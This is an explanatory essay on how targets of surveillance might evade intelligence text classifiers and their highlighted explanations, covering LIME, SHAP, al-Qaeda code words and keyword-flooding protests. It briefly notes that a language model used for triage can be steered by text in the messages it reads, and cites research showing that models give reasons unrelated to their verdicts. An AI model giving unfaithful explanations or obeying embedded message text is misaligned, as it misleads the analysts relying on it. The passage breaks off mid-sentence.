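# How targets of collection can mislead text classifiers and the evidence they highlight

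## How machines select and highlight text, and who can interfere

Signals intelligence agencies intercept far more text than their staff can read, so software does most of the sorting. Some programs look for a telephone number or a word on a list. Others use a text classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, to score each message, and only messages with high scores go to a person. These programs can also highlight the words behind a score, much as a search engine puts query terms in bold. An analyst with a long list to get through may look at little besides the highlights before deciding whether to open an item.

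Targets of collection, the people whose communications an agency gathers, could gain in two ways from interfering with its software. A message that the software classifies as harmless may never reach an analyst, and one that does may carry highlights that draw attention to the wrong words. How practical either kind of interference is depends mainly on what the target controls, which is usually only the wording of the message. Agencies publish little about their systems, so much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments and neighbouring fields such as spam filtering.

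### From interception to the analyst's screen

The Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the British parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, gave a detailed account of how GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, selects communications. It described two processes, which both start with a choice of "bearers", the separate channels inside fibre-optic cables. The committee put the world's total at about 100,000 bearers, of which GCHQ taps a small share at any time.

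In one process, a system compares passing traffic with a list of "simple selectors", which are specific identifiers that relate to a target, and discards whatever doesn't match. For ordinary targeted warrants, selectors include email addresses and telephone numbers. The other process covers fewer bearers and uses broader criteria. Selection rules discard most of the traffic, and automated searches that combine several criteria are then run on the rest. The Intelligence and Security Committee (2015) explained that criteria are combined because this makes false positives much less likely. Analysts receive the hits as an index, like a page of search results, and use it to decide which items to open. They cannot search or read anything outside it. In the statement introducing its report, the committee added that analysts rank the list and read only a tiny percentage of what GCHQ has collected.

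Most of this is triage, meaning automated sorting that decides which items a human analyst sees and in what order. The committee used the word only for a later step, in which analysts thin out what the simple selectors have caught. Every item at that step relates to a known target, yet analysts never look at the vast majority. The committee's passages on selection don't mention a trained classifier, but redactions hide most of the technical detail, so the passages don't show whether one was used.

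A change of wording does nothing against a match on a telephone number. Interference through text only makes sense where the software reads content. Take the message "The parcel is with Marta tonight" and a system that does read content. The sequence would run roughly like this:

1. A program compares the message with a watchlist, a list of words or phrases whose presence selects a message for further examination. "Marta" is on it.
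2. A classifier gives the message a score.
3. The system compares the score with a cutoff. Below the cutoff, the message goes no further.
4. Above the cutoff, the message takes a place in the analyst's list, and the software highlights the words that it credits with the score.
5. The analyst decides whether to open it.

This composite draws on official and leaked documents for the matching and the list, and on ordinary practice in text classification for the score and the highlights.

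For most targets of collection, a low score is more useful than a misleading highlight, because a message that falls below the cutoff usually reaches no analyst and nobody sees its highlights. Misleading highlights usually matter only at the last step, when an analyst reviews the messages the system has selected and may pass over one because the marked words look dull. However, an auditor may sample rejected messages, and a system that only ranks messages, without a cutoff, leaves all of them nominally within reach.

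### Keyword equations at the NSA

A watchlist takes minutes to write, and a bad one can bury the person who wrote it. A leaked advice column shows how this went at the NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart. It ran in *SIDtoday*, an internal newsletter, in September 2004, and *The Intercept* published it in 2018 from the Snowden archive. Raul (2004), in *Ask Raul*, replied to a colleague who wanted to know why his "dictionary category" kept hauling back a mess. A dictionary here is a watchlist, and a dictionary equation is a logical expression over its terms. Raul's specimen was this one:

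`( 'AEROSOL' AND 'GENERAT' )`

The analyst evidently wanted aerosol generators, but the system matched letters anywhere in a word, so "GENERAT" also hit "regenerate" and "regeneration". A space before the pattern would have removed many of those matches. The AND operator was a worse problem because it let the two patterns occur anywhere in the same item. An advertisement for hairspray on a web page made by "Microsoft HTML Generator" satisfied the equation. Raul recommended a proximity operator, `'AEROSOL' WITHIN 12 'GENERAT'`, which requires the two terms to be close together.

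Some hits came from chance strings of letters in encoded attachments. Email software often converts attachments into base64, a code that writes binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionaries ignored capitalization, so two of the 64 possible characters at each position in random base64 match a given letter. The seven letters of "generat" therefore turn up by chance about once in 34 billion characters. That is rare in a mailbox, but GCHQ told the British committee that a single bearer on one transatlantic cable carries 10 gigabits a second. At that speed, a bearer full of base64 would produce such a hit roughly every half-minute.

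Analysts who got too many irrelevant results then made things worse by adding "defeats", terms that exclude any item containing them. In Raul's example, an analyst noticed news reports among his hits and added "PRESS" as a defeat. This removed the news reports, but also anything containing "impress" or "suppress", and a sentence about pressing the button to activate a bomb. Raul wrote that such an analyst soon has more defeats than search terms and has lost the traffic he wanted.

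Raul blamed the analysts for nearly all of this. His column is one insider's opinion and gives no counts, so we cannot use it to estimate what share of hits was junk in 2004, let alone now. But the faults he lists still apply, because they are properties of pattern matching.

Even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent messages when very few are worth reading. Suppose that 100 messages in ten million are worth reading, and that a detector catches all of them with a false positive rate (the share of innocent items that it wrongly flags) of 0.1 per cent. It also flags about 10,000 innocent messages, so an analyst opens around a hundred items for each useful one. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises in any search for rare items in a large volume of traffic.

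### Scores, weights and cutoffs

Each term in a keyword equation is either there or not. A classifier can treat "Marta" as strong evidence and "parcel" as weak evidence, and add them up. The plainest version is the naive Bayes classifier, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, set out for spam. With "wanted" and "innocent" in place of their "spam" and "legitimate", the formula is:

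$$\log\frac{P(\text{wanted}\mid X)}{P(\text{innocent}\mid X)}=\log\frac{P(\text{wanted})}{P(\text{innocent})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid\text{wanted})}{P(X_i\mid\text{innocent})}$$

Here $X$ is the message and each $X_i$ is one of its features, usually the presence of a particular word. The left-hand side is the message's score, the log-odds that it is wanted. The first term on the right is a constant that reflects how common wanted messages are in general. Every other term is the weight of a word, which is positive if the word is more frequent in wanted messages, negative if it is more frequent in innocent ones, and zero if it is equally frequent in both.

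In a made-up example, there is one wanted message for every 1,000 innocent ones, which contributes −6.9 in natural logarithms. "Parcel" is twice as frequent in wanted messages (+0.7), "Marta" is 500 times as frequent (+6.2) and "tonight" is equally frequent in both (0). Ignoring the small contributions of absent words, the total is zero, so the message is as likely to be wanted as not. Without "Marta", the odds drop to 1 to 500.

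Whether an analyst sees the message then depends on the cutoff someone has set. Lowd and Meek point out that lowering the cutoff makes the filter miss fewer of the messages it should catch but wrongly flag more of the others. A sender tries to exploit the negative weights by padding a message, which means adding harmless text to lower its score.

Naive Bayes is called "naive" because it assumes that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. "Parcel" and "Marta" together count for exactly the sum of what each counts alone, even if the combination is much stronger evidence. Lowd and Meek also used a maximum entropy filter, also called logistic regression, which learns its weights by separating the two classes directly. It still adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. For both kinds of model, marking the words with the largest terms in the sum gives a faithful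 highlight without any special technique.

A transformer classifier has no such list of terms. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's chatbots and BERT, an early and widely used language model with roughly 340 million adjustable numbers. It turns each word into a vector, recalculates every vector several times based on the surrounding words, and produces a score in its last layer. The effect of "Marta" on the score therefore depends on the rest of the message. It may be large next to "parcel" and very small next to "happy birthday". The score is still compared with a cutoff, but nobody can read off which word was responsible for it.

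An agency could also give the message to a general language model with an instruction such as "decide whether this concerns a smuggling route". The model writes its verdict as text, or as a number if asked, and the verdict depends on the wording of the instruction as well as on the message. The intercepted message enters the model in the same stream of text as the instruction, which gives anyone who wants to interfere a weak point that a table of word weights does not have. Anyone checking the verdict can also get reasons from the model in fluent prose, but those reasons may have had nothing to do with the verdict.

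### How software picks the words to highlight

**Attention.** Many neural networks contain an attention mechanism, which assigns each word a share of a fixed total and mixes the words' vectors in those proportions. The easiest way to highlight text is to colour the words with the largest shares, since the network has already computed them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether these words drive the output. They compared attention with two other measures of importance using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on which 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Attention and gradients (explained below) agreed at about 0.37 on film reviews and at only about 0.1 on a task of sorting newsgroup posts. In one negative review, the model's attention fell mostly on "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other attention weights that fell mostly on "was", and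 the output stayed at 0.01.

Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the existence of alternative weights does not make the original ones useless, and they offered tests for when attention can serve as an explanation. Both sides worked mainly with an older kind of network. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that those classifiers had a single attention mechanism, whereas transformers have many. The correlations should therefore not be assumed to hold for current models, but the warning still applies, because an attention weight records how a model mixed its inputs at one step, and later steps can undo that mixing or make no use of it.

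**Gradients.** To make a gradient highlight, the software computes how fast the score would change if the numbers representing each word changed very slightly, then marks the words with the steepest slopes. This takes only one pass back through the network, but it requires access to the model's internals and a score that varies smoothly. The method doesn't work on a hard rule such as "flag anything that contains 'Marta'", because the score jumps from 0 to 1 and has no slope. A slope also describes the effect of tiny changes, but a sender can't change a word by a tiny amount, only include it or leave it out.

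Deleting words avoids that problem. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one word at a time and records the drop in the score. It fails when either of two words is enough to produce the score, because removing just one changes nothing and both look irrelevant. LIME and SHAP address this by deleting words in combination. Both are post-hoc explainers, methods that estimate which parts of an input drove a finished model's output. In their general form, they require only the ability to run the model many times.

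**LIME.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed replacing the complicated model with a simple one that imitates it around a single message. For a model $f$ and a message $x$, LIME looks for the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

The candidates $g$ are simple models, normally weighted sums. Each $z$ is an altered copy of the message, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros showing which of the original words remain in that copy. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by capping the number of words the explanation may use.

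*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how the standard LIME software works. The software picks a random number of distinct words and deletes every occurrence of them from the text. It repeats this 5,000 times by default, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. It then highlights the words with the largest coefficients. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that this gives sensible results for simple models, such as linear ones and small decision trees. They also found that the results can depend on the setting that controls how quickly $\pi_x$, the weight given to each copy, falls off with distance from the original text. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative influence at one value of this setting and a positive influence at another. They know of no principled way to choose the value. *Explaining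 the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) had already shown that poor settings can make LIME miss important features altogether in tabular data.

LIME is still useful for finding ordinary mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94 per cent on held-out examples. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which showed that the classifier was relying on words from message headers, a flaw that accuracy alone would have hidden. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

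**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it jointly, and treated the words as players and the score as the payout. The share of word $i$ is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all words in the message, and $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out word $i$. The bracket is the change in the score when word $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front makes the sum equal to the average change over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time.

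Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that take the form of a sum, only Shapley values have three properties together. The shares add up to the model's output (counting from a baseline), absent features get a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution grows. Exact calculation uses every subset of a message's words, and 20 distinct words have more than a million subsets, so practical versions sample them. One of these, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with weights chosen to produce Shapley values.

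### A message of three words

Strip "The parcel is with Marta tonight" down to its content words, and let the model be an honest and very crude one. It outputs 1 for any text that contains "Marta" and 0 for any other. Three words make eight subsets:

| Words left in the message | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| parcel | 0 |
| tonight | 0 |
| parcel, tonight | 0 |
| Marta | 1 |
| parcel, Marta | 1 |
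| Marta, tonight | 1 |
| parcel, Marta, tonight | 1 |

For LIME, take all eight rows and weight them equally, so that the task is an ordinary least-squares fit of

$$g=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{parcel}+\beta_2\,\text{Marta}+\beta_3\,\text{tonight}$$

where each word stands for 1 if present and 0 if absent. Because the eight rows cover every combination, each coefficient is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "Marta" that is 1 − 0 = 1. Two of the four rows with "parcel" have output 1, and so do two of the four without it, so its coefficient is ½ − ½ = 0. "Tonight" gets 0 in the same way. The fit has no error at all, which means that unequal weights on the rows would not change it. Mardaoui and Garreau reach the same result in their general analysis: for a model that tests for one word, LIME gives that word one and the others zero.

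For "Marta", SHAP gives a weight of ⅓ to the empty set, ⅙ to "parcel" alone, ⅙ to "tonight" alone, and ⅓ to both words together. Adding "Marta" to any of these subsets raises the output by 1, so its value is ⅓ + ⅙ + ⅙ + ⅓ = 1. Adding "parcel" or "tonight" never changes the output, so each gets 0.

SHAP and the least-squares fit can give different results on slightly harder models. If a model flags any message that contains "parcel" or "Marta" or both, leave-one-out gives both words zero, as described above. SHAP and the least-squares fit each give both words ½, which is reasonable. The Shapley values add up to exactly 1, the model's output for the full message, but the fit also includes a constant of ¼, so it predicts 1¼.

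Only the last row of the table is a message that somebody sent. The explainer made up the other seven, which are fragments such as "parcel tonight" that may not resemble any real input to the model. Such inputs are usually called out-of-distribution. They do no harm with the honest "Marta" model, because its rule treats fragments and real messages alike. But *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated that a builder can make a model give one kind of answer to real inputs and another to the explainer's fragments.

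### Faithful and convincing

Suppose the software had instead highlighted "parcel" and "tonight", though neither word had any effect on its output. An analyst on a smuggling case might find those words more persuasive than a first name, but the explanation would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. They think an explanation that is plausible but not faithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with reasons that had no part in producing it.

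People cannot tell by looking whether a highlight reflects how the model reached its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better work with highlights does not settle the question either. A system could mark random content words when its verdict is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the verdicts that came with highlighted words, and their accuracy would rise, even though none of the highlights explained how the model reached its verdict.

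Erasure is a more direct test. A tester deletes the highlighted words to see whether the output changes, then keeps only those words to see whether the output stays the same. "Marta" passes both checks because deleting it changes the output from 1 to 0, and the word alone still yields 1. "Parcel" and "tonight" fail both. Erasure also relies on fragments, so it has the weakness just described. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation of a complex model to be faithful on every input, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and kind of text.

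A faithful highlight, one that accurately shows why the model flagged a message, can still mark a word that is useless as evidence. For example, the model may flag a message because it contains the name "Marta", when Marta is only the sender's aunt.

The reasons that language models give for their own verdicts need the same scrutiny, and the evidence on them is recent and mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for a decision and an explanation. Other models then predicted what the first would decide in a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. Seeing the explanation eliminated between 11 and 37 per cent of the prediction errors, but 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 stayed on course in a traffic dilemma,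 citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes of the pedestrians were swapped.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It calls such self-explanations "questionably faithful" and argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit them. Another approach is to compare a model's stated reasons with its SHAP values, as *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) does for three small models and financial records. Those models did little better than guessing at the task itself (average scores of 0.53 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance), so they are a poor guide to stronger ones. The test by Mayne and colleagues seems right for triage because it measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do with the next message. But they tested it on patient records, employee profiles and similar data written out as sentences,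 so the results may not carry over to intercepted messages from people with something to hide.

### Who can interfere with what

NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a presentation, Vassilev, a NIST author, lists capabilities including control over the training set, control over the model or its source code, and query access, which is the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs. For text triage, most of these reduce to three positions an attacker can hold.

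| Attack | What the attacker can change | Who plausibly holds the position |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | The wording, length and layout of their own messages | Almost any target of collection |
| Training-data | Some of the examples that the classifier later learns from, and sometimes their labels | People whose posts or messages end up in a training set; annotators; data suppliers |
| Model-level | The model itself, including how it responds to an explainer's test inputs | Developers, vendors, insiders, an intruder in the supply chain |

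Slack and colleagues assume an attacker in the model-level position. Their attacker deploys the classifier, and customers and regulators probe it with LIME and SHAP. A smuggler who writes to Marta is not in that position, but a contractor who sells an agency its classifier is.

Targets of collection may influence a classifier's training data without trying to, if analysts label the targets' intercepted messages and someone retrains the classifier on them. Even then, the targets supply only the text and the agency supplies the labels, which limits how the targets can influence the model.

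Query access matters for every category in the table, and it is the biggest difference between a target of collection and a spammer. A spammer can open an account with the mail service, send test messages to it and see which ones arrive. Someone under surveillance can't tell whether any analyst read a message, but they can still test messages themselves if the agency uses a commercial classifier that they can also obtain.

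## Coded messages and keyword flooding aimed at intelligence collection

People who suspect that an agency reads their email, and who cannot test its software, have to guess what the software looks for. Members of al-Qaeda guessed that it looked for revealing words and replaced them with code words, ordinary words with hidden meanings they had agreed on. Protesters made the same guess and filled harmless email with words they thought the agencies were searching for. Most of the evidence on code words comes from criminal and immigration cases in which lawyers argued over what particular emails meant. The evidence on flooding comes almost entirely from press reports and the protesters' own statements.

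### Najibullah Zazi and "The marriage is ready"

In September 2009, Najibullah Zazi and his accomplices were preparing to bomb the New York subway. In the days before the planned attack, Zazi wrote to his al-Qaeda handler, known as Sohaib: "The marriage is ready." American investigators were already monitoring Sohaib's email account, which led to Zazi's arrest, according to Just Security's *A Terrorist Conspiracy Via Email*, a report on a later trial at which Zazi testified.

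Zazi was therefore detected through the address he wrote to. A selector for Sohaib's account would have caught the message even if Zazi had written about the weather. No code word could have protected him, because he had also emailed Sohaib several times for urgent help with mixing the explosives and had given him a phone number in Colorado.

Zazi pleaded guilty in 2010 and became a government witness, so no jury had to decide what his email meant. He said that "marriage" and "wedding" referred to the plot. His explanation is easy to believe because he was finishing his bombs when he wrote the message, although cooperating witnesses usually hope for a shorter sentence and so have a motive to please prosecutors.

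### Abid Naseer and the Manchester wedding

Abid Naseer, a Pakistani student in Manchester, had written to the same handler some months before. From late 2008 he told Sohaib about several women he was considering as wives. On 3 April 2009 he wrote that the two sides had agreed to hold the *nikah*, an Islamic wedding, "after the 15th and before the 20th of this month". Police arrested him five days later.

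American prosecutors eventually told a jury that Naseer had planned to set off a car bomb at a Manchester shopping centre. This is how they read his emails, as Just Security reported:

| What Naseer wrote about | What prosecutors said it meant |
|---|---|
| Nadia, a "crystal clear girl" | Ammonium nitrate, which forms white crystals |
| Huma, "very weak and difficult to convince" | Hydrogen peroxide, which is hard to prepare |
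| Gulnaz, "fond of money" | A bomb made with spices, which can be expensive |
| Girls' demands for "Jewellery, Dresses, beauty things" | Ball bearings to serve as shrapnel |
| The *nikah* | The attack |

Even the wording of the last email varies between reports. VICE News quoted Naseer as writing of the other family that "they said you should be ready between those dates". Just Security began its quotation at "You should be ready", which makes the family's message read as Naseer's own instruction.

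Britain never charged Naseer, one of twelve men police had arrested. Police released him on 21 April 2009, and the government then tried to deport him as a threat to national security. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that can hear evidence in secret. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates see that evidence on behalf of the appellant, who is not shown it.

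The tribunal first had to decide on bail. Mitting (2009), in *‘XC’, Shoaib Khan, Abdul Wahab Khan, ‘VE’ and ‘UF’*, gave its reasons for refusing (Naseer was "XC"). The case rested so heavily on seven emails that the government's barrister conceded that the tribunal could not withhold bail from any of the men if MI5, the domestic security service, had plainly misread the emails. MI5 thought that the girls' names could refer to ingredients for a bomb and that the wedding was "most likely" an attack. Naseer's barrister called this far-fetched and argued that the other emails on Naseer's hard drive would show these seven to be innocent social chat.

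At that stage, SIAC had to accept MI5's assessment unless it was clearly wrong. SIAC found that it wasn't, without deciding who was right. Mitting acknowledged that nobody had found any explosives and called this "at least a significant gap" in the government's case.

After a full hearing, SIAC ruled in May 2010 that Naseer was an al-Qaeda operative. The European Court of Human Rights summarised the ruling in *Abdul Wahab Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), a decision on a complaint by another of the arrested men. SIAC found Naseer's explanation of the emails utterly implausible and said it would have rejected it even without the secret evidence. It also found that Sohaib was certainly an al-Qaeda operative and that the women in the emails stood for explosives, but it gave its reasons for these two findings only in a closed judgment. SIAC still allowed Naseer's appeal against deportation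 because he risked ill-treatment in Pakistan.

Critics of the ruling objected in an openDemocracy report that a British criminal court would not have admitted the intercepted emails. The Crown Prosecution Service later gave another reason for not charging anyone, saying it had no evidence of training, research or the purchase of explosives.

The United States indicted Naseer in 2010 and tried him in Brooklyn in 2015. Representing himself, he told the jury that he had been "a bit desperate" to find a Muslim wife, that he had met Sohaib in a chat room, and that the emails contained no code. The prosecution replied with evidence from outside the emails. MI5 officers had followed him for weeks without seeing him with a woman. A former girlfriend testified that he had called off their wedding in late March, only days before he told Sohaib about a wedding. Zazi, who had never met Naseer, said that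 the talk of weddings and the women's names resembled the code Zazi himself had been told to use.

The jury convicted Naseer on all three counts, and the judge sentenced him to 40 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Al-Qaeda Operative Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2019. The court considered the evidence Naseer objected to necessary background for jurors to understand his communications with al-Qaeda, according to Bloomberg Law's *Al-Qaeda Conspirator’s Material Support Conviction Upheld* (2019).

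The outside evidence is much stronger than the prosecutors' word-by-word key. Nadia shares an initial with nitrate, Huma with hydrogen, and Fozia, another of the women, with flour, but Gulnaz does not share one with spices. A key that can use an initial, a personality trait or both will match many names to many substances, so its fit is weak evidence that Naseer used it. But the jury did not need to accept every row of the table to conclude that he was not writing about women. His own account also had problems. In 2009 he had suggested that the emails were about real girls under false names, and he had used "Huma" in a false online identity of his own.

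Public accounts do not make clear what first led MI5 to Naseer. It cannot have been the email about the *nikah*, because the police arrested him five days after he sent it, and officers had been following him for weeks by then. He wrote to Sohaib only from an internet café, deleted the emails he had sent, and left photographs of the shopping centre in a drafts folder so that his handler could open them without Naseer sending them. These precautions give little protection if an agency is monitoring the account at the other end, as the Americans were by the time Zazi wrote to it.

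### Why a wedding

Al-Qaeda's use of "wedding" to mean "attack" was already known when Naseer used the word. Fong, Roussinov and Skillicorn (2008) mentioned in *Detecting Word Substitutions in Text* that the organisation had made this substitution for a time. They thought the choice was obviously aimed at human readers, since much of what people say about an attack they might also say about a wedding. Both happen at a particular place and time, and someone has to get all the participants there on time. "The wedding is on Friday and the brothers from London are coming" gives a date and a group of people without using any word that seems out of place.

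Coded messages look less like ordinary ones as a correspondence goes on, because the ingredients, supply problems and changes of plan in a bomb plot each need a counterpart in the cover story. Naseer's emails eventually mentioned so many prospective brides that Just Security called them "almost comical". Someone who read the whole series would have had more reason to doubt the story than someone who read only the last email, who might well have believed it.

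If people write "wedding" when they mean "attack", software that compares messages with a watchlist will miss the substitution whenever the list contains "attack" but not "wedding". An agency that knows the code can add "wedding" to the list, but it will then also collect messages about real weddings.

A statistical filter can use information that a human reader would ignore, such as how common each word is. Fong and colleagues noted that "attack" was the 1,072nd most common word in English on one list and "wedding" the 2,912th. The frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so "wedding" should be about 2.7 times rarer. A group that writes "wedding" as often as it would otherwise write "attack" therefore uses the word more than it should, and a program that counts words could in principle notice. To pass that test, the group would need a substitute about as common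 as "attack". Fong and colleagues gave "complex" as an example, but "the complex will be tomorrow" makes no sense to a person. (They were building software to find words that do not fit their sentences, and they assumed that careful groups would match frequencies.)

The difference in frequency is a possible clue, but probably a poor one. A filter that relied on it alone would mostly flag engaged couples, because people planning a real wedding, and their families, use the word far more than 2.7 times as often as other people.

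A trained classifier might give "wedding" a positive or negative weight, depending on its examples. If none of the wanted messages in its training data used the code, "wedding" would be more frequent in the innocent ones and would get a negative weight. The code word would then both hide the plot and lower the score, as padding does. If the training data did include messages in this code, the weight could be positive, but that might not help much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "wedding" appears in one wanted message in 20 and in one innocent message in 200, and that there are 1,000 innocent messages for every wanted one. The word makes a message ten times as likely to be wanted, but about 100 innocent messages would still contain it for each wanted one. Real weddings are common enough that the word could hardly be strong evidence by itself.

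Sohaib's email address was much better evidence. A prosecutor told the Brooklyn jury that Sohaib "wasn't emailing anyone who wasn't al-Qaeda". If that was true, almost any message to him deserved attention, and an analyst who knew it would read "The marriage is ready" differently than if it had been sent to a caterer.

### Codes that never reached a court

Courts see only the codes that fail, so the Zazi and Naseer cases make coded language look less effective than it may be. A message about a wedding that passed through a filter and was never connected with a crime would not lead to a trial or appear in a transcript. Nobody can work out how often such codes succeed without knowing how many people used them unnoticed.

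The two cases are also not independent. Both men wrote to the same handler, apparently under similar instructions, and Zazi's account of the code was part of the case against Naseer. The cases are therefore closer to one observation of al-Qaeda's practice in 2009 than to two. They also don't show how well the code concealed anything from software that reads content, because the address was enough to draw attention to Zazi, and it is unknown what first drew attention to Naseer.

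Investigators also settled on the meanings after the arrests, when they already had a theory of the plot. In August 2009 MI5 said only that the girls' names could stand for ingredients. By 2015 prosecutors had assigned a substance to each of several names. The later reading may well be right, because American prosecutors had Zazi's testimony and more time. But it is weak evidence of what an analyst could have understood in March 2009 from the emails alone.

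False alarms are just as hard to count. An analyst may read a plot into an innocent message, and if the suspicion comes to nothing, there is usually no public record of that either. After the Manchester arrests, for example, SIAC cleared Shoaib Khan, one of the five men whose appeals it heard, of knowing about Naseer's plans. The government had already withdrawn its deportation notices against two others who were arrested. The government gave its detailed reasons in secret, so we cannot tell whether it had changed its mind about what they had said or done.

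None of the accounts of these cases mentions a text classifier. They describe people reading emails from a suspicious account, following a suspect and questioning witnesses. The agencies may still have used classifiers, since they have good reasons to keep their software out of court. But without evidence that they did, neither case can serve as an example of a target deceiving a classifier or of a classifier detecting a coded message.

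### Jam Echelon Day and ScareMail

Flooding targets a different weakness, the many innocent messages that a watchlist selects. The best-known attempt was directed at Echelon. *Critics Questioning NSA Reading Habits* (Loeb, 1999) described Echelon as a global interception system that the NSA operated with British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand partners. Subscribers to the Hacktivism mailing list declared 21 October 1999 "Jam Echelon Day" (Mother Jones, 1999). They asked internet users around the world to send at least one email containing at least 50 suspicious words.

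According to the appeal, which is archived on the Information Security News mailing list, participants did not need to know the real watchlist. They could use words like "revolution" and "manifesto" without writing coherent sentences, because Echelon's computers supposedly did not understand language and only searched for certain words.

The plan could have had some effect on a crude enough system. The previous section's hypothetical detector wrongly flagged about 10,000 of ten million messages. If one in every thousand senders had joined in, and the detector had flagged all their messages, false alarms would have doubled. Analysts would have had to open about 200 items for each useful one instead of about 100.

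But 50 trigger words in no particular order are easy to recognise. An agency could set aside every message that contained an implausible number of them or copied the list in circulation. That rule would also throw out a real message with the same list pasted underneath, a risk similar to that of the "defeats" that Raul warned his NSA colleagues about.

Duncan Campbell, who had written a report on Echelon for the European Union, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Protesters Give Cyber-Spies an E-Earful* that the protest would have no effect, because the agencies were "used to electronic warfare and screening out noise". A newspaper story archived in the Federation of American Scientists' *October 1999 News* (1999) predicted that the impact would probably never become public. That prediction has held up better than the confident ones, since no hit counts from before, during and after the day of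 the protest have come to light.

When the protest was repeated in 2001, the organisers had given up the original aim. In a message archived by Politech, another mailing list, they wrote that it would hardly affect Echelon if every email user in the European Union sent the entire keyword list, and that they only wanted publicity. LinuxSecurity (2001) reported that they afterwards claimed a "rousing" success in raising public awareness. They had no more access to Echelon's computers than the organisers in 1999, so their estimate of its capacity was also a guess.

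After Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the NSA, the artist Ben Grosser tried to make the noise harder to remove. His browser extension *ScareMail* (Grosser, 2013) adds a short, menacing story to the signature of every new Gmail message. Grosser replaced the nouns and verbs in Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451* with "scary" ones, and the extension generates each story from the altered text with a Markov chain, which picks each word according to the few words before it. Because every story is different, a filter cannot remove them just by looking for copies. The sentences are also roughly grammatical, which makes them less conspicuous than a bare list of keywords.

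Grosser did not know the NSA's search terms, so he took his from a list the Department of Homeland Security used to search social media, and called them "a best guess". Many are everyday words such as "plot", "facility" and "dock", and he argued that searching for them would become pointless if every email contained them. That is true of searches for single words, but much less true of searches that also require a particular sender, place or language, as the combined searches GCHQ described to the British committee may.

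The two systems Grosser named as targets would also respond differently to ScareMail. PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from American internet companies, starts from an identifier such as a target's email address, so a frightening signature in someone else's email does not cause the programme to collect it. XKeyscore, a tool for searching intercepted traffic, can search by content and is more likely to return ScareMail's stories. Grosser did not publish measurements of ScareMail's effect on either system.

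The stories have recognisable features, too. Some of the novel's proper names survive, so "Montag" or "Clarisse" occasionally appears among the keywords. Grosser also published the source code, so an agency could use it to generate thousands of these stories and train a classifier to recognise them, or have its software ignore the signature and score the rest of the email.

ScareMail adds suspicious words to its users' own messages, so someone with a real secret has little reason to install it. They would benefit only if a great many other people used it and their own email stayed free of those words.

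## Evasion seen in working mail filters and online platforms

Agencies publish almost nothing about people who evade their triage, but outsiders can observe people trying to evade the filters that mail providers and social media companies run. Archives preserve spam as spammers sent it, and a researcher can join a public chat server and record what appears. This material shows real senders dealing with working filters, although the researchers seldom know how a filter works or what it blocked.

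### Hidden text in spam

Spammers often write in HTML, the markup language of web pages, which lets a sender set the size, colour and position of every word. White text on a white page is invisible to the recipient, but a filter that strips out the formatting will still count the words. Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, searched for such text in a public archive of about 8.4 million spam emails, which Bruce Guenter had collected at addresses set up to attract spam. They selected English emails from 2003 to 2018 that used HTML and did not load images from elsewhere, which left about 1.2 million after some technical exclusions.

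For each email they made two lists of words. The first was the filter's view, meaning the text that remained once they had removed the formatting code. For the recipient's view, they displayed the email in a browser, took a screenshot and ran optical character recognition, which turns a picture of text back into text. They then calculated the Jaccard distance between the two lists:

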